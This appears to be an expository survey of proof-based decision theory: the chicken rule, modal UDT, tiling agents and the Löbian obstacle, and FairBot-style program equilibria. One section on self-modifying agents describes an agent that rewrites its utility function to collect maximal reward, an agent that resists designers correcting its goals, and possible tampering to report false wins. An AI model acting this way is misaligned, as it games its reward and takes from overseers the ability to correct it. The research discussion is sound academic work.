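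Probabilities can go wrong in the same way. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world where action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. If the agent's intuition assigns 99% probability to "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and to "A() = 2 → U() = 5", the agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Dai's mathematical intuition could therefore be perfectly accurate and still lead the agent to a much worse action, so a designer must require more of it than accuracy.

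### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy in 2011, and Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) built it into an agent with three steps:

1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u".
3. Return the action with the highest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action.

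In the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" directly from the text of U. If PA also proved "A() = 10 → U() = 0", it would prove A() ≠ 10, since U cannot return both numbers. The chicken rule would then make A take the $10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound (proves only truths), the spurious proof does not exist. The Löb argument fails at its second line, because A no longer responds to a proof of P by taking the $5.

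The same reasoning shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. More generally, if PA proves a utility for every action, the agent takes the action that PA proves to be best. The agent cannot prove this about itself, because the argument assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove.

The first step requires the agent to know that certain proofs do not exist. Slepnev used an oracle because no ordinary search can always show this. *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) approximates the rule with ordinary computation. The agent first finds one conditional for each action and notes the length L of the longest proof. It then looks for proofs that it will not take some action, up to a much greater length such as 10 to the power L. If the agent found a spurious conditional, the genuine one may have a proof within the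 larger limit. The two conditionals would then together prove that the agent will not take that action, which triggers the rule.

Benson-Tilsen asked whether agents that know their search order have any alternative. He proved that if the designer knows the possible actions and utilities but not which action leads to which utility, only two search strategies guarantee the best outcome. The agent can first look, for every action, for a proof that the action yields an infinite utility. Such a proof can exist only if PA refutes the action, so an agent that finds one takes an action PA has refuted, which is the chicken rule in another form. Or, if the possible utilities have a highest value, the agent can first look, for every action, for a proof that the action yields that value.

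Any other strategy starts with a lower number for some action. The world can then give another action a payoff higher than that number, and the Löb argument may lead the agent to reject the first action whatever its actual payoff. The result covers only agents with a halting oracle in a world whose payoffs depend only on the action and are easy to prove, so it is narrower than the corollary's title, "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win", suggests.

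Benson-Tilsen was not fully satisfied with the remedy. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he thought it unclear whether a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The natural analogue is to take any action whose probability is 0, but in the framework he considered, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

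### Modal UDT

The second of Benson-Tilsen's strategies leads to a simpler agent without a separate chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein present it as follows, with outcomes in place of utilities:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o", return a
return a default action
```

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, with the payoffs used earlier, the agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to 3. It finds none, because the copy always makes the same choice. It then tries 2, proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. Searching from the best outcome down serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that the action led to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the soundness of PA, or another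 action that really achieves the best outcome.

This protection covers only the agent's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the yield is 3. If the procedure examines Med before High, it returns Med as the best action. The method therefore cannot determine in general what would happen if an arbitrary program acted differently.

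Slepnev later removed the programs as well. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, the agent and the world are sentences of PA. Suppose someone offers an agent chocolate if it says yes. Let A be true if the agent says yes and let U be true if it gets chocolate. Then

U ↔ A and A ↔ □(A → U).

The second formula makes the agent say yes exactly when PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate. PA does prove this, so A and U are both true. If the offer changes so that the agent gets chocolate for saying no, the first formula becomes U ↔ ¬A. If PA is consistent, A is then false and U is still true. The agent has "chosen" the other answer, although A and U are fixed sentences whose truth values never change.

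These formulas belong to provability logic (GL), which adds the box to ordinary propositional logic, along with rules that capture everything PA can prove in general about its own provability. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, so a computer can always work out whether a formula is a theorem. Slepnev's agent in this setting is called modal UDT, and a computer can calculate its behaviour without an oracle.

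The method can also choose whole policies, which makes it UDT 1.1 with provability in place of the undefined conditional. Slepnev applies it to an absent-minded driver who gets home by continuing at the first of two identical intersections and exiting at the second, but cannot tell which one he is at. The driver sees a coin flip at each intersection. One sentence represents what he does on heads and another what he does on tails, and the agent compares all four combinations by how many of the four possible pairs of flips get him home. Doing the same thing on both results never works. Continuing on heads and exiting on tails works for one pair, and so does the reverse, so the agent picks one of these two policies and gets home a quarter of the time.

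Benja Fallenstein studied when modal UDT gets the best available outcome. A decision problem is extensional if every agent that takes a given action gets the same outcome. This is a formal version of fairness, but as already noted, for any given agent one can build an "evil" problem that penalises whoever acts as that agent does. So no agent of this kind can win every extensional problem.

In Fallenstein's positive theorem, the agent can use a theory stronger than PA. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 add the consistency of PA+1, and so on. For every provably extensional problem, modal UDT using PA+n gets the best outcome once n is large enough. In the evil problem aimed at modal UDT with PA, for example, a version with a strong enough theory can prove what the weaker one does and then do the opposite. But the required strength depends on the problem, and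 every version has its own evil problem. The theorem also doesn't cover problems whose payoffs depend on whether PA can prove what the agent will do. Modal UDT can fail on quite simple problems of this sort, which is a serious gap in a theory for agents that face predictors.

### The wrong impossible worlds

Fallenstein gave an example of a deeper defect. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays $0. If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets $10, because PA cannot have proved that the agent would not take action 1. Action 1 therefore seems clearly better, but modal UDT with PA takes action 2.

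The explanation uses models of PA, which are mathematical structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers form one model. Nonstandard models also contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and in some of these models an extra number counts as the code of a proof that does not exist. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. Modal UDT in effect judges an action by all the models in which it takes that action, and these models are its impossible worlds.

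In this problem, "PA proves that the agent does not take action 1" is true in every model where the agent takes action 1. The search order acts as an implicit chicken rule, so in these models the agent takes action 1 in response to that proof, which does not actually exist. The problem sets the payoff in these models at $0, so PA proves that action 1 leads to $0.

The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Let A₁ be the sentence that the agent takes action 1. The claim is A₁ → □¬A₁.

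1. Assume that PA proves the claim. Then PA also proves that A₁ leads to $0, by the terms of the problem.
2. PA proves that action 2 leads to $5, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent can therefore take action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to $10 or to $5.
3. If the agent takes action 1, PA has then proved two incompatible payoffs for it, and so proves ¬A₁.
4. So if PA proves the claim, the claim is true. PA can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves the claim.

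A stronger theory would avoid this trap, but one can set a similar trap for any theory. The example is worse than an evil problem because nothing alerts the agent or its designer. In a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, modal UDT can prove nothing useful about either action and takes its default action, which at least shows that something is wrong. In Fallenstein's example, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent takes the action with the higher payoff. If "what would happen" means what PA proves would happen, the agent has chosen optimally.

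### Short proofs

Scott Garrabrant proposed using proof length to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. A proof that taking the $10 leads to nothing has to use the fact that the agent will not take it, and one might expect this to make the proof long. He conjectured that if PA has a proof of φ → ψ that is much shorter than any proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is what would really have followed from φ. He did not define "much shorter" or "really", and a full definition of "really" would already have solved the problem.

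*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers with this program:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise return 0
    otherwise return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise return 2
```

Action 2 always yields 5. PA is consistent, so we would expect action 1 to yield 10. But PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". To see why, suppose within PA that A returns 1 and U does not return 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise U would return 0. By the agent's code, its search succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". PA also proves that the search succeeded, and therefore that A returns 1 and U returns 10.

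Therefore, since PA is consistent, it does not prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0", so adding "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0" to PA produces no contradiction. That sentence was the starting supposition, so PA with it added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, such a theory must be inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means it proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0", and the agent takes the safe 5.

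PA cannot prove the opposite conditional, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because in some models of PA, PA counts as inconsistent, and in those models the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have gotten 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

In one variant, both conditionals are provable. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, the length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only as the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, because running the agent shows that it returns 2, which makes the conditional vacuously true, but that proof must be longer than n. The gap in length can be arbitrarily large, and the shorter proof supports the wrong answer.

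One defense of the short proof is that counterfactuals should depend on what the reasoner knows. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so perhaps an agent that reasons in PA should treat PA's consistency as an open question. That would justify uncertainty about whether action 1 yields 10 or 0, but the short proof gives certainty that it yields 0. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a more convincing diagnosis, which is that the proof reasons backward from the action to its cause by inferring from "A() = 1" that the search must have succeeded. In a causal graph, cutting the arrows into the action prevents such inferences, but nobody had a good equivalent for logical facts. Troll Bridge, a later problem for agents that use probabilities, depends on a similar backward inference from an action to the inconsistency of the agent's reasoning.

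*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes another version of the conjecture, based on a measure of distance between a set of axioms and a statement, but an update to the post notes that this version also has a counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* also bases counterfactuals on proof length, but builds them into a variant of logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. This gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but it requires replacing ordinary probability distributions with a more general kind of valuation.

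### Doing without the rule

Other attempts look for a less artificial way than the chicken rule to stop the agent from learning its action. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested reasoning as if every agent had a tiny chance of acting at random. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent can compare them all. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, this would work only if their random actions were correlated. If those actions are independent and both copies almost always defect, a copy that randomly cooperates will almost certainly meet a defector. Cooperation then appears to be worth about 0 and defection about 1, so both copies keep defecting.

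Another possible approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem follows from three standard rules for the box together with self-referring sentences, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid it. An agent that acts on proofs in PA cannot adopt this solution just by reinterpreting the box, because provability in PA obeys all three rules.

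A more direct proposal has the agent try to prove what U would return if A were replaced by a modified agent, identical to A except that it returns 5 in the present situation. This replaces the statement "if A returns 5, U returns x". Because the modified agent does return 5, the new statement has no false premise, and the argument from Löb's theorem no longer applies. The agent takes the $10 whatever order it searches in.

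The reply to this proposal was that the substitution is a causal intervention, much like CDT's, and may fail in the problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver. Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar substitution in 2014. He agreed that it evaluates actions correctly when payoffs depend only on what the agent does, but he wanted to understand agents that use deduction to recognise their own copies. The substitution assumes the division between agent and world that an embedded agent has to find from within, and it can miss a copy of the agent written in different code.

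The substitution also changes how other programs respond. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to construct programs that cooperate based on proofs about each other, and some of these exploit an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. An agent that models itself with its decision replaced by "cooperate" is modeling such an opponent, so it concludes that cooperating would gain it nothing and defects.

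## 2013–2015: Agents that must trust the successors they build

Löb's theorem matters again when an agent that acts on proofs can build another agent. The first agent then has to judge a program that will keep choosing actions after the first agent has stopped. An agent that rewrites its own code is in the same position, with the new version as its successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when such an agent would approve a successor much like itself. They called agents that do this tiling agents, because nearly the same design repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

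### A parent, a child and a goal

In this model, a parent has a goal G and reasons in a formal theory T that is at least as strong as PA. An action is safe if it either changes nothing important or achieves G, and Safe(b) is the sentence that action b is safe. The parent performs an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. One available action is to build a child that follows the same rule, perhaps with faster hardware or better search methods.

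Suppose the child also reasons in T, and let the box now mean "T proves". The parent can read the child's code and would like to argue as follows:

1. If the child performs b, it has proved that b is safe. So □Safe(b).
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe. That is, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. So everything the child does is safe, and building it is safe.

Line 1 follows from the child's code. But by Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for an action b only if T proves Safe(b). To prove line 2 for every action the child might consider, T would have to prove that all of them are safe, including unsafe ones such as setting fire to the laboratory. A sound theory cannot prove this, so the parent cannot approve the child, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

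The parent can't get around this obstacle by proving that the child will never find a proof that arson is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if T proved that it has no proof of some sentence, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Giving the child a stronger theory doesn't help either. If the child's theory proves everything T proves, and T can verify this, then a parent that proved the child's theory sound would also prove T sound.

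The obstacle applies only to proofs the parent has not seen. If the child hands over a finished proof that b is safe, the parent can check it line by line and accept b. But the parent can't accept all the child's future proofs in advance, or all its own. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that a machine about to rewrite itself cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

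The parent's code makes it act on its own proofs without first proving T sound, but lets it build a child only if it has a theorem about what the child will do. The child therefore has to meet a requirement that the parent does not. A designer could add an exception that approves any successor acting only on proofs in T. Successors could then search better, but they could never change their logic, and the approval would rest on the designer's trust in T instead of anything the parent had worked out.

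### The Vingean principle

A parent that could work out each of the child's actions beforehand would not need general claims about the child's proofs, but it would also have little reason to build a smarter child. The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must be able to reason about a successor without predicting its particular actions.

The entry *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how to do so. In the tiling model, the corresponding rule is that the parent may mention the child's actions only inside a quantifier. It may prove "for every action b, if the child performs b,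 then b is safe", but its argument must not depend on knowing which b the child will choose.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, did much of this work. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed it in a 2015 technical report (announced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). They thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Proof is useful here because a theorem can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them.

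### Why a chain of weaker theories runs out

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound, so a parent can approve a child that reasons in something weaker. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be PA with an extra axiom for every property φ that PA can express: "for every n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Let T₂ extend T₁ with the same axioms about T₁. (These theories are stronger than the PA+1 and PA+2 used with modal UDT, which add only claims of consistency.) Three generations then look like this:

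| Generation | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | T₂ | T₁ |
| Parent | T₁ | T₀, which is PA |
| Child | T₀ | Only something weaker than PA |

The grandparent reads the parent's code and sees that the parent will act only on proofs in T₁. The axioms of T₂ state that whatever T₁ proves about the safety of an action is true, so the grandparent can conclude that everything the parent does will be safe. This includes building the child, even though the grandparent has never examined its design. The parent approves the child in the same way. To approve a successor that also reasons in PA, the child would need an axiom that whatever PA proves is true, but PA has no such axiom and cannot consistently include one about itself. PA can prove that some of its own fragments are sound, so the line of successors could continue for a while, but each generation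 would be able to prove less than the one before.

A family that starts with T₁₀₀₀ lasts longer but ends the same way. The theory T_ω contains the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that reasons in T_ω can approve a successor that uses any one of these theories, but it has to pick one, and after that only finitely many generations can use a theory stronger than PA. The indices can continue past ω through larger ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so no starting point avoids the problem.

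The descent also loses useful mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins. PA can prove this for a starting hydra of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove the general result, because PA proves that it has a proof for each height, and T₁ has an axiom that PA's proofs are correct. If the safety of some action depended on the general result, a parent using T₁ could take that action but its child, using PA, could not.

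### Chains that never end

Reversing the order to keep the theories from weakening along the chain makes the first theory inconsistent. In the reversed chain, each theory Tₙ has the axiom that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so every agent can approve a child that uses the next theory, without end. But the theories all follow one pattern, so T₀ can verify that raising every index in one of its proofs by 1 gives a proof in T₁. If T₀ proved a contradiction, T₁ would too, and by the axiom the contradiction would be true. So T₀ proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

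Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the construction by putting a condition on the axiom:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

Here □ₙ₊₁ means "Tₙ₊₁ proves", and ψ(n) states that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets, which is much stronger than PA. For any particular n, an agent can check ψ(n) by calculation, so it can always use the axiom about its own child's theory. But it cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, since that would mean proving ZF consistent. The argument about raising indices needs such a proof, so it no longer works.

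This gives an infinite line of agents, each with a proof that justifies activating the next, and none of them reasons in a theory weaker than PA. But the first agent, reasoning in T₀, would hold a false belief that ZF is inconsistent. Assuming in T₀ that ψ(n) holds for every n leads to a contradiction by the old argument. T₀ therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, or equivalently that ZF is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematician believes this, yet the agent would be willing to bet that a long enough search through ZF's proofs will find a contradiction.

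The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, and tells the agent nothing about which number it is. The new axiom is that if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. An agent now performs an action only if it can prove that everything will be safe for the next κ steps. Suppose the parent acts at one step and the child takes over at the next:

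1. The child will act only if it has proved that the κ steps from its takeover will be safe.
2. If κ > 0, the parent can conclude that κ − 1 of those steps will be safe.
3. The parent checks the present step itself, which makes κ steps in total.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to check.

So the parent can approve the child, and the child can approve a grandchild in the same way. The theory is also consistent. When κ is 0, the new axiom holds trivially. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then so is everything the theory proves, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true for every whole number κ. Someone outside the system can therefore set κ to a million in the agent's theorem and know that the family will be safe for a million steps.

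The agent can't complete this reasoning, because it would have to trust its theory for every value of κ. Its goal refers to a number it knows nothing about, and it is hard to say what κ would represent for a real agent or what believing such a theory would mean. Both constructions prove that tiling without a steady loss of strength is mathematically possible, but neither is a plausible account of what a sensible agent should believe.

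Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related technique, model polymorphism, in HOL, a computer system for writing and checking proofs. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein worried that purely theoretical work would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The two ran into difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious, the most important of which came from HOL's own polymorphism, which lets one statement cover many types of object.

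### Asking for less than proof of safety

Another approach is to weaken what the parent must establish. Suppose an agent may perform any acceptable action, where

Acceptable(b) ↔ Safe(b) or □Acceptable(b).

Under this weaker standard, the parent can easily trust the child, because "if b is provably acceptable, then b is acceptable" follows from the definition. But this is the premise of Löb's theorem, so T proves that every action is acceptable, including the arson.

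Weaver's more careful alternative adds to PA a predicate meaning "assertible", without assuming that every sentence is either assertible or not. Such a system can in effect verify its own soundness, and an agent using it can accept another agent's judgement that a particular action is permitted. Handing over the power to act is harder, so Weaver suggests that the second agent only reason and report what it finds, while the first agent carries out the action. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that it must leave some parts of its code unchanged.

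That is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents the agent from improving the protected part. It also assumes that the boundary holds, and an agent with access to its own hardware may be able to change the protected part anyway. A theory of embedded agents would have to explain why the agent would not want to make that change.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* weakens the agent's self-knowledge instead. Its agents have true knowledge and consistent beliefs based on strong evidence, but they do not always know whether they know something. This may describe people quite well, but it does not help a parent agent whose child acts on proofs in PA.

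Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong gave no tiling result, and Demski and colleagues' own results for agents that maximize expected utility date from 2025.

### Self-modification without embedding

In a different line of work, researchers dropped formal proofs and asked what a perfect expected-utility maximizer would do if it could change itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later steps.

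Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers that a bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Utility function it judges by | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to modifying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its current one or the new one | Seeks it |
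| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it is about to install | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent exploits the bug. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible total, and the agent gets it without winning a game. The ignorant agent doesn't notice that a new policy would change its later moves, so it is indifferent between keeping its code and wrecking it. The realistic agent keeps its utility function because the present agent cares about winning, and a successor satisfied with any position would win fewer games.

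For the realistic agent, the value of an action that installs a policy π′ is

E[u + γV(π′)],

where u is the utility of the present step and V(π′) is the value of what π′ will do afterwards, both judged by the current utility function. Suppose π′ would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, and after the others π′ does no better than the agent's original, optimal policy. Installing π′ is therefore strictly worse than keeping that policy, and an optimal agent won't do it. The same argument applies at every later step. Harmless changes, such as faster code with the same behaviour, are still allowed.

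Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as nearly tautological, since these agents maximize the same quantity that measures their performance. They also acknowledge that keeping one's goals isn't always desirable. A realistic agent resists designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function, and may remove code that makes it explore or learn better values. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins.

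The Löbian obstacle does not arise in this model because the agent never has to trust reasoning it hasn't done itself. To compute V(π′), it predicts what its successor would do after every possible observation, which the Vingean principle rules out. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an embedded agent must use models that fit inside the world they describe. Such an agent could not completely model a successor more capable than itself. The realistic agent also knows from the start which actions will modify it and how, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues hope to relax.

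Their model also requires that the agent's observations depend on its moves in the world but never on its code, which excludes any predictor that reads the code. Like a realistic agent, a CDT agent that rewrites itself before Newcomb's predictor examines it judges the change by its current utility function and correctly foresees what the new code will do. But the theorem does not apply to this agent, because what it finds in the box depends on the code the predictor reads.

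## 2014–2026: Agents that read each other's source code

Program games center on predictors that read an agent's code, which that model of self-modification leaves out. Each player submits a program, which receives the other programs' source code and returns an action. The players then get the payoffs of those actions. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee studied the Prisoner's Dilemma in this form in the 1980s. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

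In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such stable outcome is mutual defection. All three found a program that does better, now usually called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, which it checks using a quine, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used so far (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 if only one defects), two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

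The test for identical code is very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one of the two programs is enough to make the test fail, and that a C++ version and a Python version will defect against each other. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but the list would cover only programs the designer had thought of. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's action, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

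### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the test for identical code with a search for a proof:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C", return C
    otherwise return D
```

If PA is sound, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when its opponent does. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and all either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

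The two FairBots cooperate, as Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Suppose different people wrote them. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the code of the first program, □B → A. By the code of the second, □A → B.
2. So if PA proves both A and B, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
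4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. PA can carry out lines 1 to 4 by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. Both searches find their proofs, so both programs cooperate.

This is the kind of self-fulfilling proof that made the agent in the 5-and-10 problem take the $5. Here it leads to a good outcome because FairBot is designed to cooperate when it finds a proof, but Löb's theorem also leads to mutual defection if the programs are designed to defect when they find one. CupodBot, for example, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the same six lines shows that two CupodBots defect against each other.

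The proof uses only what the two programs do, so they can be written in different languages. They can even search for proofs in theories that contradict each other, as long as the theories share a part strong enough for the argument.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3. PrudentBot, from the same paper, adds a test:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
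       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D", return C
    otherwise return D
```

The added test checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot fails this test. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but only because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. PA cannot prove that this search fails, because it would then prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove it, because it has PA's consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate with itself.

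Once the added test succeeds, PrudentBot's behaviour towards FairBot depends only on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and the Löb argument applies as before. The same is true of two PrudentBots. The table shows what each program does and the payoff it gets.

| | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | defects, 1 |
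| PrudentBot | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | defects, 3 | defects, 1 |

PrudentBot considers how its opponent treats a third program, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that something of this kind is necessary to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that a program X cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot's search succeeds, and PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with X. If X's choice depends only on what PA proves about how its opponent treats X, then X cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

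The paper argues that a program has no duty to repay CooperateBot's trust, though some readers may think it does. Its example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it doesn't, so with suitable payoffs it plays the part of CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody thinks the person should therefore spread the virus to friends. The example works because nobody cares about the welfare of viruses. If the person did care, the payoffs would be different and the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

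No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. The problem largely remains among programs that act only on proofs about behaviour. If two such programs ever act differently, some third program of the same kind cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both defect against DefectBot. TrollBot would probably be a rare opponent, but nobody has found a precise definition of "optimal" that excludes opponents like it.

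### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search covers infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run it. Let FairBotₖ be the version that considers only proofs of at most k characters, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has such a proof. When two such programs face each other, a proof about one program's search might have to describe a search for proofs about the other's search, and so on, until the proof exceeds k characters.

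Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that removes this worry. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. If the formal system proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than a certain function of log k, which depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system encodes it in order to reason about it. For an efficient encoding, it is enough that f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log k, as k itself does.

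Now let p(k) be "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate" and let f(k) be k. The code of FairBotₖ ensures that □ₖp(k) → p(k), so the copies cooperate once k is large enough. The proof fits within the limit because, like the six lines above, it reasons about the search in general terms instead of going through it step by step. k appears in the proof only as a numeral. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, that numeral has 333 binary digits, while the search allows proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters.

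The result extends to programs that are not copies of each other. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a search limit that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate if both limits are large enough.

Critch also uses FairBot to challenge causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. What one prints has no effect on the other, so a CDT agent would say that either program could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by printing D. Critch replies that no program can get 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. The argument shows that the CDT calculation includes an impossible outcome, but it doesn't provide a general way to evaluate actions an agent won't take. FairBot doesn't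 need one, because it never compares its options.

### What a computer has checked

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote out the theory of bounded programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Earlier work had assumed that a formal system can verify one of its own proofs with a second proof at most a fixed multiple as long. Duclaux and colleagues chose a particular formal system and proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the bounded Löb theorem. That step took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them. A reader still has to trust that the ten basic definitions express the intended concepts.

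The project also settled what happens when FairBotₖ meets CupodBotₖ, whose code is the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues designed their formal system so that swapping the two words throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs always take opposite actions. FairBotₖ cannot be the one that cooperates, because it is unexploitable. It defects and gets 3, while CupodBotₖ cooperates and gets 0.

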